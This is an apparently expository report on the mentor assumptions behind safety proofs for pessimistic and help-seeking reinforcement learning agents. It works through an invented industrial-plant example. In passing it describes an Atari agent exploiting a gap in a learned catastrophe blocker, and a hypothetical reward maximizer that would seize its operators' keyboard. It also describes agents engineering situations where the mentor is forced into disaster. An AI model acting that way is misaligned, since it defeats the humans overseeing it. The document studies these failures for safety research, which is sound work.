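# What safety guarantees for pessimistic and help-seeking agents require of the human mentor

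## Why a learner that cannot afford a fatal mistake needs a mentor

Help-seeking agents are learning programs that hand a decision to a mentor, usually imagined as a human, when they cannot tell what an action will lead to. Researchers study them as a way to solve the problem of safe exploration, which is how a program can learn a task by acting in the world when some actions do irreversible damage. Pessimistic agents, a related design, judge each plan by the worst outcome they still consider plausible, and most of them also ask for help. Several of these agents come with mathematical proofs that they avoid irreversible harm while needing the mentor less and less. Each proof assumes something about the mentor that may not be true of a real one.

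### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward that scores the result. At first it has no information about which actions earn high rewards, so it tries them and gradually favours those that earned high rewards. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. The support of a policy is the set of actions to which it gives a probability above zero.

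The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state or action, and the probabilities of reaching each next state, which depend only on the current state and the action taken. Some proofs drop that last restriction and let what happens next depend on the whole history. In either setting, a trap is a state from which the agent can never recover the long-term value it has lost.

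Many agents represent their beliefs as a set of world-models, which are hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions and gives rewards. The prior is the probability the agent assigns to each world-model before it has observed anything. The posterior is the probability it assigns to each after raising the probabilities of models that predicted its observations well and lowering the rest. Proofs about such agents usually assume realizability, meaning that one of the world-models is true.

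Regret measures how far the agent's total reward falls short of a benchmark. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) compares the agent with the best possible policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the mentor, so an agent that only matches a mediocre mentor has zero regret. The usual goal is sublinear regret, which means that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Regret of √T, for example, is 100 after 10,000 steps (0.01 per step) and 1,000 after a million steps (0.001 per step). If regret is linear, the average loss does not shrink to zero. For agents that run forever, some papers use a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which multiplies the weight of a reward once for every step of delay, and 1/(1−γ) takes the place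 of T.

### Heaven or Hell

Trial and error works when the learner can recover from its errors. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the problem of permanent errors with a small example called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has observed indicates which is which.

Kosoy's argument uses two environments that are identical except that the effects of the two actions are swapped. Until the agent acts, both environments produce the same observations, so its posterior equals its prior and it cannot tell them apart, however much it computes. Once it acts, it knows which environment it is in, but that knowledge is useless if it chose the wrong action.

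A short calculation, which is not in Kosoy's paper, shows how large the loss is. Suppose that from the second step onward the reward is 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and that the agent picks the first action with probability p. The agent has no data yet, so p is the same in both environments. Expected regret is (1−p)(T−1) in the environment where the first action leads to Heaven, and p(T−1) in the one where it leads to Hell. These sum to T−1 for every p, so any algorithm has expected regret of at least (T−1)/2, which is linear in T, in at least one of the two environments.

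This difficulty has long been known in the theory of general-purpose agents. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which defined the idealized agent AIXI, reported that the error bounds known for sequence prediction have no simple counterpart for an agent that acts. A wrong action, unlike a wrong prediction, can change everything that follows. In general environments, traps therefore make regret bounds impossible, as Cohen and Hutter (2020) state in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

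### Assumptions that remove the trap

Reinforcement learning nevertheless has a large stock of regret bounds. They hold because their authors assume something that takes Hell out of the example.

One such assumption is that the environment resets. In the episodic setting that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the agent acts for K episodes of H steps each, and regret is the sum of its shortfalls, each measured from the start of an episode. If every episode begins afresh, the agent can lose at most H steps of reward to a ruinous action. Another such assumption is that every error is recoverable. *A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way* (2025) surveys bounds for learners that run indefinitely without discounting. The bounds it lists cover "communicating" decision processes, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and a somewhat broader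 class. Both assumptions suit a video game, but not surgery or a spacecraft (Kosoy's examples), unless a simulator reproduces every relevant detail of the real thing.

A less obvious way around the problem of traps is to judge the agent only from its current position. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its policy's performance approaches the best still attainable from that position. An agent in a trap passes this test, because every policy does equally badly there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this lenient standard is dangerous. If no policy in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose all ability to bring about its own destruction, which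 they call incapacitation.

The proof relies on the agent never ceasing to explore. Suppose the agent gave up on some course of action after n attempts. There is a computable environment that matches the true one up to that point and gives maximal reward forever once the agent makes attempt n+1. An agent that must do well in every computable environment cannot ignore that possibility, so it keeps trying without end. If each attempt has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1−ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

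The remaining way to avoid fatal mistakes is to give the agent prior knowledge. Some researchers supply the exact safety constraint, so the agent can identify catastrophic actions in advance. Others supply a policy known to be safe, usually together with resets. Both approaches address the danger, but somebody has to write the knowledge down in a form the program can use. Kosoy's case for a human in the loop starts from the premise that people who can do a task already have this knowledge, and that much of it is intuitive and hard to formalize.

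### A mentor who acts and an overseer who vetoes

From here on, a mentor is the person or policy that chooses an action when the agent asks. A query is a time step on which the agent asks. Some papers call asking "deferring" or "delegating", and Kosoy calls the mentor an "advisor". The mentor's action affects the world exactly as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees the action. In Heaven or Hell, the agent needs only one query if the mentor knows the way to Heaven.

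An agent that always asked would never need to learn anything, so the proofs also require queries to become rare. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that without further assumptions, any algorithm whose rate of queries falls to zero can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even with a mentor who is certain to avoid catastrophe. The four main lines of work (pessimism over world-models, delegative reinforcement learning, online learning with a similarity measure, and the Golden Handcuffs agent) differ mostly in what they add to overcome this problem.

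A human can also help by vetoing actions. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human overseer watched every frame while an agent learned to play Atari games. Whenever the agent proposed an action that the overseer judged catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a classifier called the "Blocker", trained on the overseer's decisions, took over.

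No catastrophes occurred in Pong and Space Invaders, where the researchers had chosen simple ones. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001, but not to zero. An earlier Blocker for that game had failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found that it could replay a high-scoring level by waiting to be killed in the top right corner of the screen, a position unlike those in the training data. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting human labelling mistakes among 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut the average death rate twentyfold, because an overseer's errors carry over to any system that learns from the overseer.

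The human time required is another obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the time per judgement by the number of observations per catastrophic one and the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. If the agent already avoided most catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 would be catastrophic, and the same calculation gives 110 days. Newer systems have generally not solved this problem. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), methods that combine human takeovers with learning on physical tasks still mostly rely on the operator to monitor the system, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. In its own design, a learned intervention agent handles the timing and the correction, with human takeover as a backup.

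An overseer must recognize a catastrophic action when the agent proposes it, even if it is a strange one that no person would think of. An acting mentor need only know a safe action, as Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) explain in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. A person can avoid a disastrous sequence of steps because it is long and unfamiliar, without recognizing the danger. Cohen and colleagues concede that vetoing works better where the human can reliably spot risky actions as they arise, since it leaves a successful agent mostly undisturbed, but they doubt that humans can do this in complex environments.

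The proofs rely on the acting mentor's own actions rather than on the mentor's ability to recognize the agent's bad ones. This makes the mentor's task lighter, but if the mentor does something ruinous while in control, nobody in the scheme is there to stop it.

### A plant and four mentors

This report uses an example invented for it to compare the proofs. An agent is learning to run an industrial plant, and each hour it chooses to hold, boost or vent. Holding gives a reward of 0.6 an hour. Boosting gives 0.9 and does no damage. Venting wrecks the plant and permanently reduces the reward to 0.05 an hour. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the total reward is 7,884 for constant boosting, 5,256 for constant holding and 438 for a wrecked plant.

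Suppose the agent knows the reward from holding but has no idea which of the other two actions is the good one. Trying one at even odds gives an expected reward of 0.475 an hour from then on, less than the 0.6 from holding. An agent that maximizes expected reward over a long horizon will therefore hold forever and get 0.3 an hour less than the best policy would. Caution alone keeps the plant intact, but regret still grows linearly. A mentor who boosts even once while the agent watches can change that.

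The four mentors below differ in how they choose. The last column gives each mentor's average reward per hour while the plant stands.

| Mentor | How the mentor chooses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always holds | 0.6 |
| Mixed | Holds 95% of the time, boosts 5% | 0.615 |
| Slipping | As the mixed mentor, but vents by accident once in 10,000 choices | about 0.615 |
| Alarm | Holds, but always vents when a certain rare alarm shows | 0.6 |

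The steady and mixed mentors are safe but far from optimal. The steady mentor never demonstrates boosting, which will matter for some of the proofs. The slipping mentor's accident is a random error, so if the learner asked again in the same situation, the answer would almost certainly be different. Even so, this mentor running the plant alone would more likely than not have wrecked it within about 6,930 hours, or nine and a half months. The alarm mentor makes a systematic error, taking the same wrong action every time a certain situation arises, so asking again would bring the same answer. Until the alarm first shows, the alarm mentor's record is identical to the steady mentor's.

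### What a faulty mentor does to a guarantee

A guarantee is a theorem stating that a certain conclusion follows if certain premises hold. For example, a theorem might state that the agent never chooses an action outside the mentor's support. With the steady or the mixed mentor, this theorem still rules out venting, because venting is outside the support of both.

The theorem still holds with the slipping mentor, but venting now has probability 0.0001, so it is in the support. An agent that vented every hour would not contradict the theorem. A guarantee is empty when it holds but no longer rules out the harm it was meant to rule out. With the alarm mentor, the guarantee is empty only while the alarm is showing. Emptiness is always relative to a particular harm, and the theorem may still rule out others.

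A theorem that assumes the mentor never enters a trap does not apply to the slipping mentor or the alarm mentor, because both break that assumption. The agent might still run the plant without incident for years, but the proof gives no reason to expect it. A new proof from a weaker premise could restore such a guarantee. Weakening the premises of an empty guarantee would achieve nothing, since they already hold. An empty guarantee needs either a stronger conclusion or a better mentor.

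## The pessimistic agent and its guarantee about unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter prove their results without assuming that the mentor is competent or careful. Their agent is cautious because of its own uncertainty. It picks the plan that does best under the worst world-model it still considers plausible, and it tends to ask the mentor when that worst case looks poor compared with what the mentor might achieve. The setting is very general, in that the environment never resets, what happens next may depend on the whole history, and some errors may be permanent.

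### How the agent chooses an action

The agent starts with a countable set of world-models (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and a prior over them, which it updates to a posterior after every step. Cohen and Hutter write μ for the true environment and w(μ) for its prior probability.

It then ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps them in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. With β = 0.95, for example, the agent keeps the smallest group of top-ranked models that together hold more than 95% of the posterior. For each policy, it calculates the expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, under every model it has kept. The lowest of these figures is the policy's pessimistic value. The agent prefers the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

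Suppose the agent in the plant example has only two world-models, each with probability one half. In one, boosting is harmless and venting wrecks the plant. In the other, the effects are swapped. If β is 0.9, the agent must keep both models. Boosting and venting each have a worst case of 0.05, while holding is worth 0.6 under either model, so the agent holds. If β is 0.4, one model is enough, so the agent relies on whichever it happens to rank first and risks wrecking the plant if that model is wrong.

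### When the agent asks

The agent also has a countable set of mentor-models, which are policies the mentor might be following. It updates their probabilities only when the mentor acts.

At each step the agent samples a world-model and a mentor-model according to their posterior probabilities, and calculates the value X of following that mentor-model in that world-model. It also calculates Y, the pessimistic value of its own best plan, and draws a positive random number Z, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, the agent asks the mentor, so it is more likely to ask when X exceeds Y by more. Z must sometimes fall below any given positive number, so that even a small possible advantage sometimes leads to a query. Z must also sometimes exceed 1, the most by which X can exceed Y, so that the agent sometimes acts for itself.

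Under a separate rule, the agent asks whenever Y is zero. Zero is the lowest possible reward, so Y = 0 means every plan earns nothing under at least one of the models the agent has kept. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition. They assume that actual rewards never fall below a fixed positive number, so the agent never receives a reward of zero, although it treats one as possible.

In the two-model plant, suppose β is 0.9 and the agent already knows that its mentor is the mixed one, who boosts 5% of the time. Half the time the agent draws the model in which boosting is harmless. The mentor's value there is 0.615, which is 0.015 above the pessimistic value of holding, so the agent asks only if Z is below 0.015. This happens with probability 0.0075. When the agent draws the other model, in which the mentor's boosts would wreck the plant, it does not ask. It therefore asks with probability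 0.00375, or about once in 267 hours. Because the mentor boosts on only 5% of queries, the agent waits about 5,300 hours on average, a little over seven months, before it sees a boost. It then discards the false model, boosts every hour and never asks again.

### Matching the mentor and asking less

Corollary 6 of the paper states that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's pessimistic policy eventually falls short of the value of the mentor's policy by at most an arbitrarily small amount, and it may be higher. Corollary 7 states that the probability that the agent asks the mentor tends to zero, also with probability 1.

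The proof starts from a fact about Bayesian learning. If the true environment has a positive prior, each false world-model either loses all its posterior probability or comes to predict the same future as the true one. The remaining models therefore come to agree about the results of the agent's own behaviour. They could still be wrong about the results of the mentor's behaviour, which the agent sees less often.

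Suppose the mentor's policy remained better by some fixed margin on infinitely many steps. On those steps the chance of asking would stay above some positive number, so the agent would see the mentor act for k steps in a row often enough to predict the results accurately. If the mentor's advantage came within those k steps, the agent would find it in its worst-case calculation and take those actions itself. So the advantage would have to come more than k steps ahead. The same argument works for every k, and discounting makes sufficiently distant rewards worth almost nothing, so the margin cannot exist. Once the mentor's policy no longer has a lasting advantage, X exceeds Y + Z ever more rarely, and queries die out.

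Corollary 7 limits the probability of a query at each late step, but not the total number of queries. If the probability at step t were 1/t, it would tend to zero, but the expected number of queries would still grow without limit, though slowly (about 14 in the first million steps).

Like asymptotic optimality, Corollary 6 covers only the agent's performance from its current position onward, so an agent that wrecked the plant on its first day would still satisfy it. Protection against irreversible harm has to come from a different theorem.

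### The guarantee and its proof

In the paper, an event is a set of histories, each ending with an action. An event E happens when the history so far, including the latest action, belongs to E. For example, "someone vents the plant" is an event. E is unprecedented if it has not yet happened, no matter who was acting.

Theorem 11 covers the agent's whole lifetime. With probability at least

1 − (1−β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

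no action makes E happen for the first time unless the mentor chose that action. The constant c_E is a positive number that depends on E, and the proof defines it. Designers do not have to describe E to the agent, or even know how to describe it. They need only a limit on how much computation it takes to recognize E. One of the events in Cohen and Hutter's informal account of the work is "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

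The proof relies on an imaginary world-model, μ_E, that makes the same predictions as the true environment, μ, until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If the agent's set of world-models is rich enough to contain μ, it also contains μ_E, and c_E is the ratio of their prior probabilities, w(μ_E)/w(μ).

μ and μ_E make the same predictions until E happens, so no observation before then can favour one over the other. The posterior probability of μ_E therefore remains c_E times that of μ.

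The models that the agent ignores have a combined posterior below 1−β, so if μ_E alone has a posterior above 1−β, the agent must keep it. Any plan that begins by triggering E then has a pessimistic value of zero, because it earns nothing under μ_E. If some other plan has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition holds and the agent asks the mentor. The agent itself does not trigger E in either case.

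The argument can fail only if the posterior probability of the truth drops so low that μ_E falls out of the kept set. Doob's martingale inequality limits this risk. For any number c, the chance that the posterior of the truth ever falls to 1/c of its prior is at most 1/c, whatever policy produces the actions. Setting c = c_E·w(μ)/(1−β) gives the bound in the theorem.

The zero condition matters most when every action would be unprecedented. Suppose E is "someone acts at step one million". Any action the agent takes at that step triggers E, so if the agent has kept μ_E among its models, every plan has a pessimistic value of zero and the agent asks the mentor. One step later, E has happened without the rewards stopping, so the agent discards μ_E.

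### How close to 1 β must be

Suppose the true environment has a prior of w(μ) = 10⁻³ and c_E is 10⁻², so the prior of μ_E is 10⁻⁵. To keep the chance of failure at or below 1%, 1−β must be at most 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷, so β must be at least 0.9999999. The proof then fails only if the posterior of the true environment falls a hundredfold, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, which has at most a 1 in 100 chance of happening.

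The same β protects against many events at once. Cohen and Hutter do not state this, but it follows from their proof. For any event, the agent can fail to respect precedent only if the posterior of the truth falls to (1−β)/c_E. In the example, if the posterior never falls to 10⁻⁵, the agent respects precedent for every event in the permitted class whose c_E is at least 10⁻². The 1% is therefore the total risk for all those events over all time.

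A value of 10⁻² for c_E is generous, however. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) builds a similar model that switches its behaviour once E has happened, using a prior that halves a model's probability for each extra bit in its program. If adding the switch takes Δ extra bits, the altered model's prior is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. For μ_E, a c_E of 10⁻² therefore allows fewer than seven bits to describe the event and the switch. If they took 100 bits, about as much as a dozen characters of text, the guaranteed c_E would be about 10⁻³⁰, and the theorem would require 1−β to be about 10⁻³⁵.

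The prior on the true environment, w(μ), is easier to improve. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take the first N actions and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If this raised w(μ) from 10⁻³ to 0.9, the 1−β needed in the first example would rise from 10⁻⁷ to 9 × 10⁻⁵. It would not change c_E, because no observation can distinguish μ from μ_E before E happens. Ebtekar and Cohen consider the 2020 bound weak in that it depends on the environment's complexity, which their own agent's bound does not.

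With a high β, the agent needs more observations before it starts to act for itself, and it is less likely to outperform the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's informal account, Cohen says it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. Rohin Shah, reviewing the work for the Alignment Newsletter, raised the same doubt about pessimism in general. He argued that a method strict enough to rule out every catastrophe may not be useful enough to replace other techniques.

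Cohen replies that a much lower β might be enough in practice. For example, an agent might have one hypothesis that its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and another that it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary reward maximizer that gave the keyboard hypothesis enough weight would try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent would not, as long as it still found the satisfaction hypothesis plausible, because seizing the keyboard would earn little under that hypothesis. The argument is reasonable but informal, and it covers only dangers that some fairly probable world-model already predicts. Theorem 11 needs such an extreme β because it also covers dangers that nothing in the agent's experience suggests.

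### The premises

The performance results and the safety theorem both assume finite sets of actions, observations and rewards, with rewards between 0 and 1, but their other assumptions differ.

| Premise | Corollaries 6 and 7 | Theorem 11 |
|---|---|---|
| The true environment is among the agent's countably many world-models | Needed | Needed |
| The mentor's policy is among its countably many mentor-models | Needed | Not needed |
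| Actual rewards never fall below some fixed number above zero | Needed | Not needed |
| The world-models include every one that a program can run within a chosen budget of time and memory | Not needed | Needed |
| A program can recognize E at step t within that memory and 1/t of that time | Not needed | Needed |
| Value of β | Anything between 0 and 1 | Close enough to 1 for the event in question |
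| The mentor is competent or safe | Not needed | Not needed |

The factor of 1/t is there because μ_E has to check for E at every step. If world-models may use time proportional to t² for the first t steps, each check may take time proportional to t, since t such checks still fit within the budget. If world-models may use any polynomial amount of time, so may each check. The complexity class is only one way to ensure that μ_E is available. Cohen and Hutter note that the proof works for any set of world-models that contains, for each of its members, the version in which rewards stop after E.

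The theorem also requires that a program can simulate the true environment, including any people in it, within the chosen time and memory budget. A larger budget makes this more plausible, but it also gives the agent more world-models to consider.

The operators promise never to give rewards below a positive floor, which ensures that the zero condition arises only finitely many times. If they broke that promise and gave a reward of zero, the agent might keep asking the mentor for help forever, but the safety theorem would still hold.

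Theorem 11 does not depend on the mentor-models. The bound on the agent's own actions holds even if the agent is completely wrong about how its mentor behaves, and it is the same whether the mentor is reckless or careful.

### Where trust in the mentor enters

The guarantee can depend so little on the mentor because it doesn't cover any step on which the mentor acts. If the mentor wrecks the plant by venting it during a query, the theorem still holds.

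Concluding from Theorem 11 that no catastrophe will occur requires an additional premise about the mentor. Cohen and Hutter supply it in the discussion after the theorem, where they say that if we trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe, it will probably never happen. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), includes the premise in its summary of the result, which refers to a novel event "that a mentor would never cause".

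The gap can be expressed as a bound, although the paper does not put it this way. If E ever happens, either the agent or the mentor caused it the first time. The probability that E ever happens is therefore at most the theorem's failure bound plus the probability that the mentor causes E first. Raising β makes the failure bound as small as the designer likes, but it does not limit the probability that the mentor causes E first.

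That share also depends on the agent, because the mentor must act in whatever situation the agent creates. Suppose the agent lets pressure build up in the plant until every action, including holding, will wreck it. Let E be "someone takes an action that wrecks the plant". At the last moment every plan has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent asks the mentor, and whatever the mentor does triggers E. This is consistent with Theorem 11, which covers only the action that completes the event, because the mentor chose that action. The agent has some reason to avoid this situation, since under μ_E a plan that leads to E later gets no reward once E happens, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid it.

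Cohen and Hutter partly answer this by treating "the agent takes an action that will eventually cause E with probability at least p" as an event too, one that happens at the moment of the early mistake. Theorem 11 applies to this event if a program can recognize it within the budget. Recognizing it may be much harder than recognizing E, because the program must predict what the plant will do later. The event's description may also be longer, which would make c_E smaller and require a higher β.

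If the early mistake falls outside the guarantee, the mentor must be safe when working alone and must also avoid catastrophe after taking over from the agent at an awkward moment. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge a similar problem in their own design, where each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies, and call for research on how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event under those conditions.

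### Actions the mentor would never take

Corollary 12 appears to remove the need for a separate premise about the mentor. It applies Theorem 11 to the event that someone takes an action the mentor would have had zero probability of taking in that situation. The mentor cannot cause this event, by definition, and the agent probably will not cause it first. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent only ever takes actions the mentor had some probability of taking therefore approaches 1.

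A guarantee of this kind rules out venting with the steady or the mixed mentor but guarantees nothing with the slipping mentor. An agent that stays within the mentor's support also need not copy the mentor's frequencies. In Cohen and Hutter's example of a coin-flipping mentor, the agent's behaviour remains distinguishable from the mentor's at every β.

The corollary requires a program that can decide, within the budget, whether the mentor's probability of taking a given action after a given history is exactly zero. This is trivial for the plant mentors. With the mixed mentor, for example, the program checks whether the action is "vent". It is doubtful that such a program exists for a human mentor, because it would have to work out what a particular person could conceivably do after any history, including histories unlike anything that person has ever met. Even a perfect simulator that gave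 the person's probabilities to any desired number of digits might not show whether a probability is exactly zero, because a nonzero digit could always follow a long row of zeros.

If such a program existed, it would probably be long, which would lower c_E. Suppose that describing everything a certain person would never do took a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Under the prior that halves with each bit, the guaranteed c_E would be about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰. Corollary 12 would still hold in the limit as β approaches 1, but the bound would be useless at any β a designer could realistically set.

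The pessimistic agent has an advantage over an imitator because it does not have to learn where the mentor's limits lie. Cohen and colleagues studied agents that maximize reward while staying statistically close to a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person. In a new situation, the imitator lacks the evidence to rule out many actions that the person would never take, so it has to give them some probability, and the reward maximizer can exploit this. The pessimistic agent judges each plan by its worst plausible result, so the same uncertainty makes it cautious. Corollary 12 still requires the mentor's limits to be computable, even if nobody has to compute them in advance.

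### No deadlines and no practical algorithm

Theorem 11 gives a numerical bound that holds from the first step, whereas Corollaries 6 and 7 describe only what happens in the limit. An agent that asked the mentor at every step for the first trillion steps, and only then began to act for itself, would be consistent with both corollaries. Cohen and Hutter wrote in 2020 that they knew of no finite-time performance bounds for agents in general environments, except bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own behaviour.

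Part of the difficulty, as Ebtekar and Cohen explain, is that with a simplicity-based prior over all programs, an agent's confidence that no bad reward will ever arrive may approach certainty more slowly than any computable function. In 2026, they obtained convergence rates for their own agent by using confidence about the near future instead.

Computation is an even more immediate obstacle. Cohen and Hutter give a procedure that approximates the agent by evaluating every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a horizon beyond which discounting makes later rewards negligible. The plant has three actions, five possible rewards (the three real ones, plus the 0 and 1 that the set-up requires) and no other observations. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, which gives 15⁴⁵⁹ sequences, or more than 10⁵³⁹. The procedure has to assess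 all of them under every world-model the agent keeps. The agent is tractable only when its set of world-models is very simple.

A practical version would have to replace these calculations with something that requires less computation, which could invalidate the safety result. In his and Hutter's informal account, Cohen imagines an adversary that takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the plan look bad. Such a search is not guaranteed to find μ_E when it matters.

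A learned predictor could also replace the exact posterior. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies how this affects the guarantees of Bayesian agents, including ones that defer to mentors. A learned predictor can match the ideal one perfectly on the situations its training data cover and still make arbitrary predictions elsewhere, because the training objective does not constrain it there. If nobody triggers E during training, the data do not cover what happens after E. The protection in Theorem 11 comes entirely from a prediction about what happens then, so a learned version of the agent could lose that protection without any measurable drop in accuracy. Checking that the learned agent asks for help at the right moments would not be enough to detect the loss. Suwandi gives a counterexample in which an approximate agent makes the same deferral decisions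 as the ideal one but, in a particular environment, fails to avoid the event that the ideal one avoids.

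## The sane advisor in delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy assumes a "sane" advisor, which makes the mentor's safety a premise of the proof, whereas Cohen and Hutter leave it outside their theorem. Kosoy also assumes that the mentor sometimes takes the best action. These stronger premises allow a stronger result for an agent that faces traps and never gets a reset. Kosoy bounds its regret against the best possible policy, counted from the first step.

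### Hypotheses about the world and the mentor together

The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The agent knows the reward of every state, but not how its actions change the state or how the mentor chooses actions. It starts with N hypotheses, each with probability 1/N. Each hypothesis specifies all the transition probabilities and the mentor's full policy, and one hypothesis is true. The mentor's choice depends only on the current state, so the model leaves out a mentor who gets tired or changes their mind.

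Because each hypothesis pairs a world-model with a mentor-model, Kosoy's agent can learn what an action does from the mentor's choice to take it, as well as from the results. If every hypothesis in which boosting wrecks the plant includes a mentor who never boosts, a single boost by the mentor rules out all of them, even if the effects of boosting take years to show. Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps its world-models separate from its mentor-models, so it learns what an action does only by observing the results.

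### What sanity requires

The long-term value of a state is the best average reward the agent can obtain from there as γ approaches 1. The definition uses two properties of actions. An action preserves long-term value if no other action available in that state leads to a higher expected long-term value. An action is long-term optimal if it maximizes the discounted reward for every γ close enough to 1, so it must also avoid small, temporary losses.

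A mentor is ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

1. Every action that the mentor takes with probability above zero preserves long-term value.
2. The mentor takes some long-term optimal action with probability above ε.

In the plant, holding for an hour reduces reward by 0.3 once, and the agent can still boost afterwards, so holding preserves long-term value, while venting does not. Boosting is the only long-term optimal action while the plant stands. The mixed mentor boosts 5% of the time and is therefore ε-sane for every ε below 0.05. The steady mentor meets the first condition but never boosts, so no positive ε satisfies the second. The slipping mentor violates the first condition, and the alarm mentor violates both.

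Under the first condition, a sane mentor never takes an avoidable risk of wrecking the plant, however small. Long-term value is an expectation, so an action with even a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking the plant lowers it when another action carries no such risk. But if every available action carries the same risk, all of them count as preserving value.

This definition also covers early mistakes, which the pessimistic agent's Theorem 11 covers only in part. In Kosoy's setting, long-term value is lost when the wreck becomes inevitable, so an agent that lets pressure build to that point has already entered a trap.

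"In every state" includes states that the agent has created. A mentor who runs the plant sensibly alone may not be sane after taking over a half-built nuclear reactor whose design they don't understand. Kosoy suggests, without a formal analysis, that the mentor record their reasoning in a diary, which the agent must also keep up. If the mentor would never start work on a reactor without a written explanation, the agent would then have no precedent for starting one without an explanation.

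### How the agent decides whether to ask

The algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling. The agent samples one hypothesis according to its current probabilities, follows an optimal policy for that hypothesis for T steps, and then samples again.

Before each step, the agent checks whether every surviving hypothesis gives the mentor a probability above zero of taking the planned action in the current state. If so, the agent takes the action; otherwise, it delegates. The check requires no query, because the agent uses only its hypotheses about the mentor.

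After each step, the agent updates the probabilities of its hypotheses using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's action. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the interval it takes only actions that all the remaining hypotheses allow, and delegates when no such action exists.

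Without the threshold η, a false hypothesis with a tiny probability could make the agent keep delegating. But the threshold can also make the agent discard the true hypothesis. Averaged over the N hypotheses, the chance of this is at most η(N−1), or 0.9% with ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001. If the true hypothesis is the least favourable of the ten, the chance could be ten times as high.

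As long as the true hypothesis survives, the agent cannot enter a trap by its own action. Any action that passes the test is one the true mentor might have taken, and under the first condition of sanity, any such action preserves long-term value.

Suppose the plant agent has two hypotheses. In the first, venting wrecks the plant, and the mentor boosts 5% of the time and otherwise holds. In the second, boosting wrecks the plant, and the mentor vents 5% of the time and otherwise holds. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the other gives the mentor zero probability of taking the planned action, so the agent delegates. Both hypotheses give holding the same probability, so the agent learns nothing when the mentor holds. If the first hypothesis is true, it takes 20 delegations on average for the mentor to boost. This eliminates the second hypothesis, and from then on the agent boosts every hour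 without delegating.

The pessimistic agent, which rarely asked for help, took about 5,300 hours to reach the same point with the same mentor. Kosoy's agent is faster entirely because it assumes that the mentor knows which action is safe, and therefore asks freely.

### The bounds

Kosoy normalizes regret to lie between 0 and 1, so that it measures the average loss per step over the agent's horizon of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. Averaged over the hypotheses, it is at most a constant C times

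ηN + t̄/T + √((1−γ)·T·ln N / η) + ((1−γ)·T·ln N / η²)·(1/ε + A),

where A is the number of actions and t̄ measures how much a recoverable error costs. The first term covers the risk of discarding the truth. The second is the cost of changing plans between intervals, and the third is the loss from following false hypotheses while learning. Delegation accounts for the last term, the only one that contains ε.

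The designer chooses η and T. A low η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but it also makes the agent delegate more. If η is proportional to (1−γ)^(1/4) and T to (1−γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate, and normalized regret is of order (1−γ)^(1/4). The number of delegations is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). Leaving out the constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 0.1 and 10 delegations, and a horizon of 100 million steps gives a regret of 0.01 and 100 delegations. The designer must fix the horizon in advance, because the right settings depend on it.

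Small regret implies protection from traps. In the plant, a wreck in the first hour reduces reward by 0.85 an hour from then on, so a normalized regret of at most 0.01 would limit the chance of such a wreck to about 1.2%.

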